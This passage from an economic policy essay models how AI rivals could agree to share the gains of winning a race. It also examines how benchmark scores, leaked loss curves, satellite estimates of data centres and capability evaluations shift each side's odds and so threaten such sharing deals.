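| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 1% to 99% |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 | 10% to 99.9% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 39.8% to 99.97% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 63.1% to 99.98% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 91.2% to 99.99% |

The range of acceptable splits narrows almost entirely because the leader's minimum rises, from 1% of the total at even odds to 91% when its chance of winning is 99%. At even odds, each side is already so afraid of losing that it would settle for 1%, so falling behind can lower its minimum by only one percentage point. The two sides can still find a deal when the leader's chance is 99%, but the weaker side gets less than 9% of the total.

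An even split remains acceptable to both rivals even when one is far ahead. Compared with an even split, winning outright would take the leader from 5,000 units to 10,000 and add about 0.30 to its utility, while losing would leave it with 1 unit and subtract about 3.70. The possible loss is about 12.3 times the possible gain, so the leader should refuse an even split only if its odds of winning are better than 12.3 to 1, or about 92.5%. The same applies to its rival, so both accept an even split for any p between about 0.08 and 0.92.

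The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* makes a similar point about any huge expansion of resources. If the total grows a thousandfold and utility is logarithmic, getting a substantial share matters a great deal, but whether that share is 50% or 90% matters much less. In Forethought's model, half of the total is 500 times what each side has today, and the whole is 1,000 times. On a logarithmic scale, an even split therefore gives each side about nine-tenths of what it could gain by winning.

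### When a test result comes before the signing

The calculation below uses the payoffs and utility function from Forethought's model to find how much the two sides would lose if a public signal arrived before they signed. Forethought does not make this calculation.

Suppose the odds are even, and a test that is right 90% of the time will soon identify the likely winner. The side it identifies then has a 90% chance of winning. The two sides negotiate after they see the result. Each gets its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus, so the favoured side gets 3,981 + 3,008 = 6,989 units and the other gets the remaining 3,011.

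Before the test, neither side knows which of these amounts it will get. With logarithmic utility, an even gamble between two amounts is worth the square root of their product, here about 4,587. Signing before the test would have given each side 5,000 for certain. The test therefore leaves each side worse off by the equivalent of about 413 units, even though they reach a deal whatever the result.

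| Accuracy of the signal | Favoured side gets | Other side gets | Worth to each side beforehand | Worth beforehand if they can sign only an even split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No signal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 75% | 5,495 | 4,505 | 4,975 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 | 5,000 |
| 99% | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9,954 | 46 | 679 | 100 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

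A signal that is right 75% of the time reduces each side's prospects by only half a percent, while a perfect one reduces them by 98%. Half of the total loss comes from the last 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. In this model, rivals could let a lot of suggestive evidence become public and still keep most of their insurance, as long as they signed a deal before the evidence became conclusive.

That conclusion depends on how the rivals bargain. Splitting the surplus equally is generous to the weaker side, which has far more to fear if the talks fail. A rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility. With a 90% signal, it gives the favoured side about 88% of the total instead of 70%. Under this rule, the prospect's value before the signal arrives is about 4,410 units with a 75% signal, 3,190 with a 90% signal and 1,230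 with a 99% signal.

The loss is much larger if the favoured side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, because it would leave the other side barely more than its certainty equivalent. After a 75% signal, that equivalent is 10 units out of 10,000, so before the signal the prospect is worth only about 316 units to each side. The same test result that lowers the prospect's value by 25 units under equal bargaining now lowers it by nearly 4,700. Modest news does little harm only if the side it favours gets better odds without also getting the power to dictate terms.

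The last column of the table covers rivals who can agree only to an even split, perhaps because neither government could defend other terms at home. News doesn't lower the value of each side's prospects until the favoured side's chance of winning reaches about 92.5%, when that value drops from 5,000 units to 100. Below that point, these rivals do better than those who can adjust the split, because neither can use the news to ask for more. They do far worse above it. With a 95% signal, for example, rivals who can adjust the split still have prospects worth about 3,880 units each, while those who can't are left with the gamble.

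### News that arrives a little at a time

A race will probably produce a long series of results, leaks and rumours instead of one decisive test. Forethought assumes that both sides learn the same things and revise the odds sensibly. If they do, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction. If both expected the US chance of winning to rise from 80% to 85% by next month, they should already be putting it at 85%. Today's p is therefore the average of its possible later values, a property that makes it a martingale.

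The surplus behaves differently because it is a concave function of p, meaning that its graph curves downwards everywhere, like an upturned bowl. Its second derivative is

−16 (ln 10)² [10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))],

which is negative whatever the odds. A move towards even odds therefore adds less to the surplus than an equal move away from them subtracts. Suppose the US has an 80% chance of winning, and next month's news will raise that to 90% or lower it to 70%, with equal probability. The surplus today is about 8,409 units. It will be 6,016 after one piece of news and 9,353 after the other, which averages about 7,685. The two sides lose 724 units on average by waiting, although the news is as likely to bring them closer together as to push them apart.

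Small pieces of news also add up. If tests are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, two that agree raise the favoured side's chance from even odds to 90%, and four that agree raise it to nearly 99%. If the rivals split the surplus equally, each loses an average of about 25 units from the news when they sign after one test, about 262 after two, and nearly 1,300 after four. These averages include cases where the tests disagree and cancel out. A government that judged each disclosure separately could conclude every time that it was harmless.

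Rivals who can sign only an even split could run out of time quickly. If the odds move in small steps, a side that now has an 80% chance of winning is about 71% likely to reach 92.5% before the odds return to even. (This follows from the lack of drift, because the average of 92.5% and 50%, weighted by the chances of getting to each first, has to equal 80%.)

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar process inside a country. Almost everyone in the US might now agree that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will do more to keep it, and the chance to agree on restrictions will pass.

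### Why both sides can gain by signing today

Even as the surplus shrinks, the side that is ahead might prefer to wait, because it could get better terms later. But a short argument shows that the two sides can always find terms today that both prefer to waiting.

Let X be the amount the US will end up with if the two countries wait. X depends on the news, on how they bargain afterwards and, if they fail to agree, on who wins. China will get the rest, 10,000 − X. (If they never sign, the loser's single unit makes the total 10,001, but the difference is too small to matter.) Suppose instead that they sign today and give the US the average value of X, written E[X]. China then gets 10,000 − E[X], which is also its average from waiting.

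Each side is risk-averse, so it prefers the sure amount. In symbols, if u is the utility function,

u(E[X]) > E[u(X)] and u(10,000 − E[X]) > E[u(10,000 − X)],

unless the news makes no difference to X, in which case waiting gains them nothing. Both sides therefore do better by signing. The argument works for any starting odds and any method of bargaining, and for other utility functions too, as long as both sides are risk-averse.

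In the earlier example, the US has an 80% chance of winning, and the news will move it to 90% or 70%. If the US and China split the surplus equally after the news, the US will get 6,989 units at 90% or 5,308 at 70%, and China will get 3,011 or 4,692.

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split the surplus equally today | 5,789 | 4,211 |
| What waiting is worth | 6,091 | 3,759 |
| Sign today for the average of the later shares | 6,148 | 3,852 |

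If China offers an equal division of today's surplus, the US should hold out, because waiting is worth about 300 units more to it. Forethought attributes this to the leader's certainty equivalent, which rises more and more steeply with p. Good news therefore improves the leader's alternative to a deal by more than bad news worsens it. China, the weaker side, should want to sign at once, because on average it loses more from the shrinking surplus than it can gain from better odds.

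China can solve the problem by offering the US more. Any deal today that gives the US between 6,091 and 6,241 units is better for both sides than waiting. Forethought makes the same argument with a side payment, which the two sides can fund from the surplus that delay would destroy.

Real leaders may still refuse a split. A government that has seen its own unreleased models may think its chances are better than its rival believes, so the two sides' demands could add up to more than the total. The weaker side may also be unable to offer enough, because its voters or generals would see accepting a 38% share as surrender before the other side has won anything.

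Another reason for waiting is the hope of growing stronger. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) considers movements with different values competing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that a small movement with room to grow should be wary of compromising early for too little, and compares it to a start-up that gets an offer from a larger company. Groupon refused a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 the stock market valued it at less than that. In Forethought's model, hopes of growth don't justify waiting, because p already includes them. A movement that is small today but likely to grow can and should ask now for a share that reflects its chance of eventually winning.

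The proof also assumes that both sides know what the resources will be worth to them. It therefore leaves out Forethought's main worry about early deals, which is that people will sign them before they are wise enough to choose well.

### How much the rivals dislike risk

Most of the numbers so far depend on logarithmic utility. With the same payoffs, a different attitude to risk can almost eliminate the surplus or make it almost impossible to destroy. The coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1 for logarithmic utility and 0.5 for square-root utility.

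| Utility | Relative risk aversion | Surplus at even odds | Surplus at 90% | Surplus at 99% | Leader accepts an even split up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Square root | 0.5 | 49% | 17.6% | 1.9% | 70% |
| Logarithm | 1 | 98% | 60.2% | 8.8% | 92.5% |
| −1 divided by resources | 2 | 99.96% | 99.9% | 99% | 99.99% |

Square-root utility makes a weaker case for sharing than logarithmic utility does, but its results are easier to believe. In the earlier square-root example, the side with an 80% chance of winning wanted at least 64% of the total, while in the logarithmic model it would settle for 16%. If the two sides split the surplus equally under square-root utility, each gets a share almost exactly equal to its chance of winning. Tomasik expects compromises to follow the odds in roughly this way, and cites the political scientist James Fearon,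 who applies the same idea to states deciding whether to fight.

With square-root utility, modest early news also does more harm than in the logarithmic model, because the terms respond more strongly to the odds. From even odds, a 75% signal cuts the value of each side's prospects from 5,000 units to about 4,665, a loss 13 times as large as with logarithmic utility. A 90% signal cuts it to 4,000, and a perfect one cuts it to 2,550. Perfect news does less harm than in the logarithmic model because losing everything is less catastrophic. The finding that rivals can tolerate a lot of suggestive evidence therefore depends partly on the assumption of logarithmic utility.

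*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies of how people adjust their spending over time. It finds that journals favour large estimates, which exaggerates the average. After correcting for this, it puts the mean coefficient at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. A coefficient of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility, so Forethought's choice of the logarithm looks reasonable for ordinary household decisions.

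Ordinary spending decisions involve far smaller changes than a 10,000-fold difference between winning and losing. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a side with a 99% chance of winning would settle for about 1% of the total. It is hard to imagine a government doing that, so a coefficient estimated from ordinary spending is evidently a poor guide to how a state would choose when it could end up with nearly everything or almost nothing.

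*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* points out a related problem with logarithmic utility. It implies that someone who now receives $100,000 a year should be as eager to get $200 million instead of $100 million as to get $200,000 instead of $100,000. Most people would care far more about the second. The second half of an enormous fortune may therefore matter even less to people today than the logarithm suggests, which would make sharing more attractive.

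There is also a good argument in the other direction. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very rich people satisfy their most urgent desires first, then spend the rest on whatever they can always use more of. Someone might collect galaxies and value twice as many twice as much, or always want more monuments to themselves. If the people who run a government have desires like these, a logarithmic utility function could describe their preferences well at 10 units and badly at 10,000.

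For example, suppose that every tenfold increase in resources adds 1 to a side's utility, and every extra 100 units also adds 1. The first effect matters more when the side is poor, and the second when it is rich. At even odds, the certainty equivalent rises from 100 units to about 4,832, and the surplus falls to about 336, or 3.4% of the total. The leader would refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed about 52%.

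These rivals still have a strong reason to avoid ending up with 1 unit, so a smaller promise suits them better. They could agree that the winner will leave the loser 100 units, or 1% of the total. At even odds, this gives each side more than half the utility gain of an even split. It also survives a much larger lead, because both sides prefer it to no deal until one has about a 75% chance of winning. That threshold rises to about 95% with square-root utility and about 99.8% with logarithmic utility. Rivals might therefore still agree to insure each other against ruin when they are too far apart, or too greedy, to accept an even split.

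### Rivals who would rather gamble

Like growers who are indifferent to risk, rivals with linear utility have nothing to gain from a deal, so there is no insurance for a public signal to destroy.

Some parties would prefer the gamble. Tomasik imagines one that wants to build a single enormous happy brain and believes a brain twice as large is worth four times as much. It would rather have a 50% chance of all the matter in the reachable universe than be sure of half. In Forethought's model, such a party would give up an even chance of winning only in return for at least 7,071 of the 10,000 units, and two such parties could never agree on a split. Tomasik thinks parties like this are rare.

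He expects diminishing returns to be more common, even among people with strong ideals. In his main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means removing most of the habitat. Each side has an even chance of winning control. If the ecologists care most about large animals and the variety of species, the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, mostly insects that matter little to the ecologists, and keep some of everything else. Each side might then be certain of getting 60% of what it wants, which is better than a 50% chance of getting all of it. Both gain because the first things they ask for matter more to them than the last, even if neither dislikes risk for its own sake.

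Governments may be less flexible if their goal is to come first. Suppose each side cares only about winning the race. The US then values its prospects at p, its chance of winning, and China values its own at 1 − p. These values always add up to 1, so anything that makes the US better off makes China worse off by the same amount. Giving the loser more resources doesn't help, because neither side cares how much it has if it loses.

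Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how a winner-takes-all view of AGI caught on in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. People came to believe that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. In Transformer's account, the US strategy became to do everything possible to stop China from getting there first. Someone who holds this view may still care about more than winning. A risk-averse government would also fear such a race if it expected the loser to be left with almost nothing, and it would have a great deal to gain from insurance.

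Caring about how one compares with a rival doesn't alone rule out a deal. If the US gets x of 10,000 units and China gets the rest, the US leads by 2x − 10,000. A government that values every unit of that lead equally has linear utility, so it gains nothing from insurance. A government that fears falling far behind much more than it wants to get far ahead would still accept a smaller expected share to avoid the gamble. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* suggests that great abundance might soften competition over status, because everyone could have a high standard of living even with large differences in wealth, but it treats the desire for power over others as a harder problem.

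In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) studied contests where winning matters more than doing well. He found that pursuing relative gains hinders cooperation between two states, but less so among more than two. Forethought's model has only two sides, so a preoccupation with coming first would harm cooperation most in a case like this.

The payoffs are uncertain too. RAND, a US research organisation, describes one view in which AGI will spread as earlier technologies did, and rivals can invest and imitate until the leader's advantage erodes. In the competing view, the leader could entrench its position permanently. Forethought's payoffs of 10,000 and 1 reflect the second view.

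If the loser could partly catch up, the payoffs might be 9,000 and 1,000. With logarithmic utility and even odds, each side's certainty equivalent is then 3,000 units, and the surplus falls from 9,800 to 4,000. The leader would accept an even split only while its chance of winning was below about 73%, because losing would be less terrible. The rivals would find it harder to agree on equal shares, but they would also lose less by failing to agree. A perfect signal before signing would cut the value of each side's prospects from 5,000 units to 3,000, compared with a cut to 100 in Forethought's version.

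## What tests, leaks and visible data centres reveal about who is ahead

The calculations so far start from each side's chance of winning, which nobody can observe directly. Rivals see test scores, rumours about unreleased models and satellite pictures of data centres, and must estimate how much a lead in any of these changes the chance of winning.

### From a lead to the odds

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use a standard formula from the economics of contests. In their model, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a performance level, which is its research capability minus whatever it gives up for safety. If the levels are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

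e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(mk₁) gives

p = 1/(1 + e^(−mD)),

where D = k₁ − k₂ is the first state's lead. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a lead in capability raises the chance of winning. If m is zero, the race is a coin flip however far ahead one side is. If m is huge, even a tiny lead wins almost for certain.

The odds of winning, p/(1 − p), equal e^(mD), so mD is the natural logarithm of the odds. In Forethought's log-utility model, an even split remains viable until the leader's odds pass about 12.3 to 1, where mD is about 2.5. With square-root utility, the limit on mD is only about 0.9.

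Suppose one side leads by 5 points on some index of capability. In the log-utility model, the effect on a deal depends almost entirely on m:

| Decisiveness per point | Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Largest lead at which an even split survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 56% | 1.8% | 50 points |
| 0.2 | 73% | 8.4% | 12.5 points |
| 0.5 | 92% | 49.7% | 5 points |
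| 1 | 99% | 94% | 2.5 points |

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when developers have to search through many ideas for one that works, because a weaker team may get lucky. They expect m to be high when the new technology builds incrementally on an existing one. AI development has involved both kinds of work, and there is no reliable estimate of m for it.

News about m can therefore be as damaging as news about the lead. If m in the example is equally likely to be 0.05 or 1, the leader has about a 78% chance of winning and would still accept an even split. If both sides then learn that m is 1, the leader's chance rises to 99% and it refuses the split, although neither side's score has changed. The same news would do no harm if the rivals were level, because mD would be zero for any m.

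The leader's chance of winning also depends on how much of the lead remains when the race ends. Suppose any lead halves every three months, and mD is 2.5 today. The leader would have a 92% chance of winning if the race ended now, but only about 54% if it ended in a year, when a sixteenth of the lead would remain. A signal is most dangerous to a sharing deal when it shows a lead that is large, accurately measured and likely to last.

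### Test scores

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale and is about the nearest thing to a public ranking of AI models. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Eight days after the release, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, named it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the index's top two models, and they were roughly tied. A government that had walked away from a deal on 10 November because of Anthropic's lead would have had to reconsider a week later.

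Leads on the index used to last longer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Small leads may not be real. In June 2026, ProPakistani, a technology news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the top spot with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, Anthropic's first lead in over a year. A later table from Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, at 161.29 to Fable 5's 161.00. Both confidence intervals run from about 158 to 170.

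Measurement error makes the odds more even. With a decisiveness of 0.5 per point, a lead known to be 5 points gives a 92% chance of winning. If the lead is equally likely to be 0 or 10 points, the chance is 75%.

Which model ranks first also depends on what the test covers. GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found it three points behind on software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have a similar weakness. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked it first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it poor at software engineering. If the race depends on which company can best automate its own programming, the company with the highest overall score may not be ahead.

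Which model is ahead on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, depends on whether a model should be tested on a setup adapted for it. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified that result.

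Tests can understate the gap between two models as well as overstate it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that agents do better with more computing power to use on a task, and that newer models benefit more from it. If testers stop the run while performance is still rising, the score is only a lower bound, and a weaker model may look closer to a stronger one than it is.

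It is harder to tell whether today's leads will fade or grow. In a recent entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, a blogger notes that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both speed-ups came from using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason, a method Anthropic adopted later. If so, a lead lasts until the rival learns the same method. The more common explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that its AI agents now help build their successors. If that is right, a company with better agents could pull further ahead each month, and a small lead today would be much stronger evidence of who will stay ahead than the history of the index suggests.

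### Models nobody outside has used

Public tests mostly cover released models, but the companies have better models that they haven't released. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the company's pretraining loss that included an unreleased model. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text before the later stages of training, and lower is better. Anthropic's chief science officer replied "in kind" on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes Anthropic's own curve and notes that companies rarely share such data.

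Anthropic's chart included three unreleased models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the capabilities index. The newest scored 186.3, against 179.4 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so even the 3-point gap between the two released models may partly reflect that difference.

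Anthropic's unreleased model was 6.9 points ahead of its best public one, more than twice the gap between the companies' public models. A rival who looked only at released products would have missed the larger gap.

Suppose one company's public models lead by 3 points and decisiveness is 0.5 per point. Without hidden models, its chance of winning would be about 82%. Now suppose both companies know that hidden models shift the lead by 7 points, but not in which direction. The lead is then either 10 points or minus 4, and the company's chance of winning is about 56%. Revealing the hidden models would raise that chance to 99% or lower it to 12%. In the log-utility model, both companies would still accept the even split if the chance fell to 12%, but the first company would refuse it at 99%.

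The December disclosure only partly revealed who was ahead, because Anthropic had no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model. 机器之心 reports that this model had a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's own code, down from 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers can't compare that with the 0.225 loss of Anthropic's newest model, because the companies measured loss on different data. Each chart shows how fast one company is improving, but little about which company is ahead.

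Even within one company, loss can rank models wrongly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, while o3 scored 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Unauthorised leaks are no easier to interpret. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, discusses its computing resources and Huawei's AI hardware. The leak drew attention because Liang was unusually specific, but the details raised more questions, such as what DeepSeek could realistically do with the computing power it reportedly had and how to interpret his comparison of Huawei's systems with Nvidia's. A leak about hardware is likely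 to stay relevant for longer than a leaked test score, because a company can release a new model much faster than a country can build a chip industry.

Companies also choose what to withhold. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had unusually good access and could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The public therefore learned more about the dangers than about the details of Anthropic's position, although Anthropic was protecting its trade secrets and had no sharing deal in mind.

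### What a satellite can see

Data centres are harder to hide than models, and they take years to build. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much heat these could remove, and estimated from this that four densely cooled buildings had 286 megawatts of power available. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were in the three buildings already running.

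The estimate for Horinger was equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of AI computing power. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 chips.

To turn this into odds, let D be the natural logarithm of the ratio between two sides' computing power, R. The contest formula then becomes

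p = R^m / (1 + R^m).

If these two sites were all that each side had, the larger side's chances would be as follows. (The calculation holds the estimate for Colossus 2 fixed.)

| Horinger's capacity in H100-equivalents | Colossus 2 is larger by | Chance of winning if m = 0.5 | Chance of winning if m = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 141,000 | 8 times | 74% | 89% |
| 81,000 | 14 times | 79% | 93% |
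| 36,000 | 32 times | 85% | 97% |

If m is 1, the central estimate is just enough to end an even split under log utility, but the split would survive at the top of the interval. If m is 0.5, the split survives across the whole interval. Uncertainty about decisiveness therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about what the data centres contain.

A single site doesn't measure a country's total computing power, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. But the national gap is also wide. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

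This kind of lead lasts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. In Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's chip output, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in the supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, falls from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold.

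Satellites can still miss large AI clusters. In *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (2026), Li, a reporter for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, visited what the article calls China's first fully homegrown cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which occupied a hall of only about 2,000 square metres. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China is using its chips without better reporting rules, and hopes that the government secretly has a good estimate.

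Observers can't tell from seeing a data centre who is training what inside it. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers use only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and warns that its figures for individual companies are tentative.

Computing power is the least reliable step in inferring a company's capability. On the day Anthropic published its loss curve, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate how much computing power the company uses for training. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but it can't see their figures either.

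Older models fit this account. Epoch AI's table gives speculative estimates of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month apart in 2025. Grok 4 apparently used more than seven times as much, but scored 147 on the index to GPT-5's 150.

The disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong page. Companies also need computing power for much besides a single training run. 机器之心 notes that Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

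News that computing power matters less than rivals thought lowers m in the table above. If m fell from 1 to 0.5, the side with 14 times as much computing power would go from a 93% chance of winning to 79%, and an even split would become acceptable again. Public information can therefore widen the acceptable set when it weakens an earlier signal that one side was almost sure to win. News that the side with more data centres also had the better algorithms would narrow the set.

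### News about everyone's progress

METR's work on time horizons is the clearest example of a measurement that reveals a great deal about AI but very little about who will win. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

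This is mainly information about the stakes, so two evenly matched rivals could learn it and still have as much reason to insure each other. They may have more reason if they conclude that losing would be worse than they had thought.

The trend is also more robust than the individual scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

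Stakes information can become rank information if one side is already ahead. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a leader three months ahead has a horizon about 1.8 times as long as its rival's. If progress were half as fast, the same lead would make it only about 1.3 times as long. Learning that progress is fast therefore makes a known lead in months look larger, and it also means there is less time to negotiate.

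### Has any of this changed what rivals will share?

No public evidence shows that a test result, a leak or an estimate of computing power has made any state or company more or less willing to share the gains from AI. Its absence is weak evidence against the Hirshleifer effect, because no government or company is known to have had a deal to share those gains ready to sign, so nobody could have seen one fall through.

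If anything, the nearest case suggests that a company can see it is ahead and still offer to cooperate. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve together with a proposal that companies adopt common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan had a chart showing Anthropic's newest model well ahead of anything OpenAI had released, and still offered to collaborate on shared measures. But his offer was about the pace of development, where both companies fear the same danger. Promising OpenAI part of its future profits would have cost Anthropic far more.

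Analysts already cite one country's measured lead over another as a reason to protect it. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei has virtually no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, so the United States should keep its export controls. It estimates that selling three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. A rival that expected to win would reason this way, but people also defended export controls on security grounds, and there is no evidence that Washington would have shared more if the gap had been smaller.

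Governments may also pay less attention to these signals than the formula assumes. In the forum discussion *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) doubted that a test score would create much political pressure. Michael Dickens replied that people with real power have kept ignoring alarming results, and guessed that politicians care more about obvious abilities, such as writing good code, than about benchmark scores. If so, a five-point lead on an index may have little effect on a treaty negotiation until someone shows the negotiators what the model can do.

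## What public information is worth to AI rivals

A test result that spoils a sharing deal may still be worth publishing. It may show that a model is dangerous while there is still time to act. It also changes how much care the rivals take as they race, sometimes for the worse. Rivals who wait for more information before signing may also write better terms.

### Warnings in time to act

In Hirshleifer's corn economy, public news of the coming harvest leaves everyone slightly better off because they can prepare for the right weather. Someone who hears the news privately gains more. A grower who gives up one unit of corn this year can produce 2.5 units next year in either a good harvest or a poor one, depending on which the grower prepares for. At the prices set before the news, a promise of 2.5 units in a poor harvest sells for 1.25 units of today's corn, while the same promise for a good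 harvest sells for only 0.75. So a grower who secretly knows the harvest will be good prepares for a poor one, sells the worthless promises to people who don't know better, and ends up with 337.5 units. If everyone had heard the news, the grower would have had 202.5.

Private knowledge makes this grower rich without improving what anyone produces. Public knowledge improves production because it changes the prices.

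An AI company that alone knows its model is dangerous may be in a similar position. Releasing the model may still be the most profitable choice while customers and investors value it as if it were safe. A developer can partly commit itself by announcing in advance how it will act on what it finds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have published frameworks that explain when they will test for dangerous capabilities and how the results will affect their decisions to develop or release a model. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without the model, and the testers measure how much the model helps.

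That result is mostly stakes information. It could be worth far more than the growers' forecast because a company can decide not to release the model at all, whereas the growers could redirect only one unit of corn in a hundred.

Other tests reveal both how dangerous a model is and how it ranks against its rivals. *How good is Mythos?* discusses a simulated 32-step cyberattack on which the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step in at least one of its ten attempts. Anthropic said that such simulations contain weaknesses common in real systems, such as outdated software and reused credentials, so defenders had good reason to check their own networks for them. Rivals learned from the same result that Anthropic had built the first model to complete the attack.

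*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August disclosures, gives another example. An unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A regulator might take this as a warning about how fast AI could start to improve itself, while a competitor might see a sign that Anthropic was about to pull far ahead.

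### Does knowing more make the race safer?

Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled how states trade safety for speed. Each of two states has a research capability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and its performance is its capability minus its safety. Their contest formula turns a lead into odds of winning, and the winner uses the technology. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the technology works and a 30% chance of a disaster that hits both states equally.

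Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins without a disaster, the state gets 1 − η, where η is the enmity between them. With η = 1, a state finds its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

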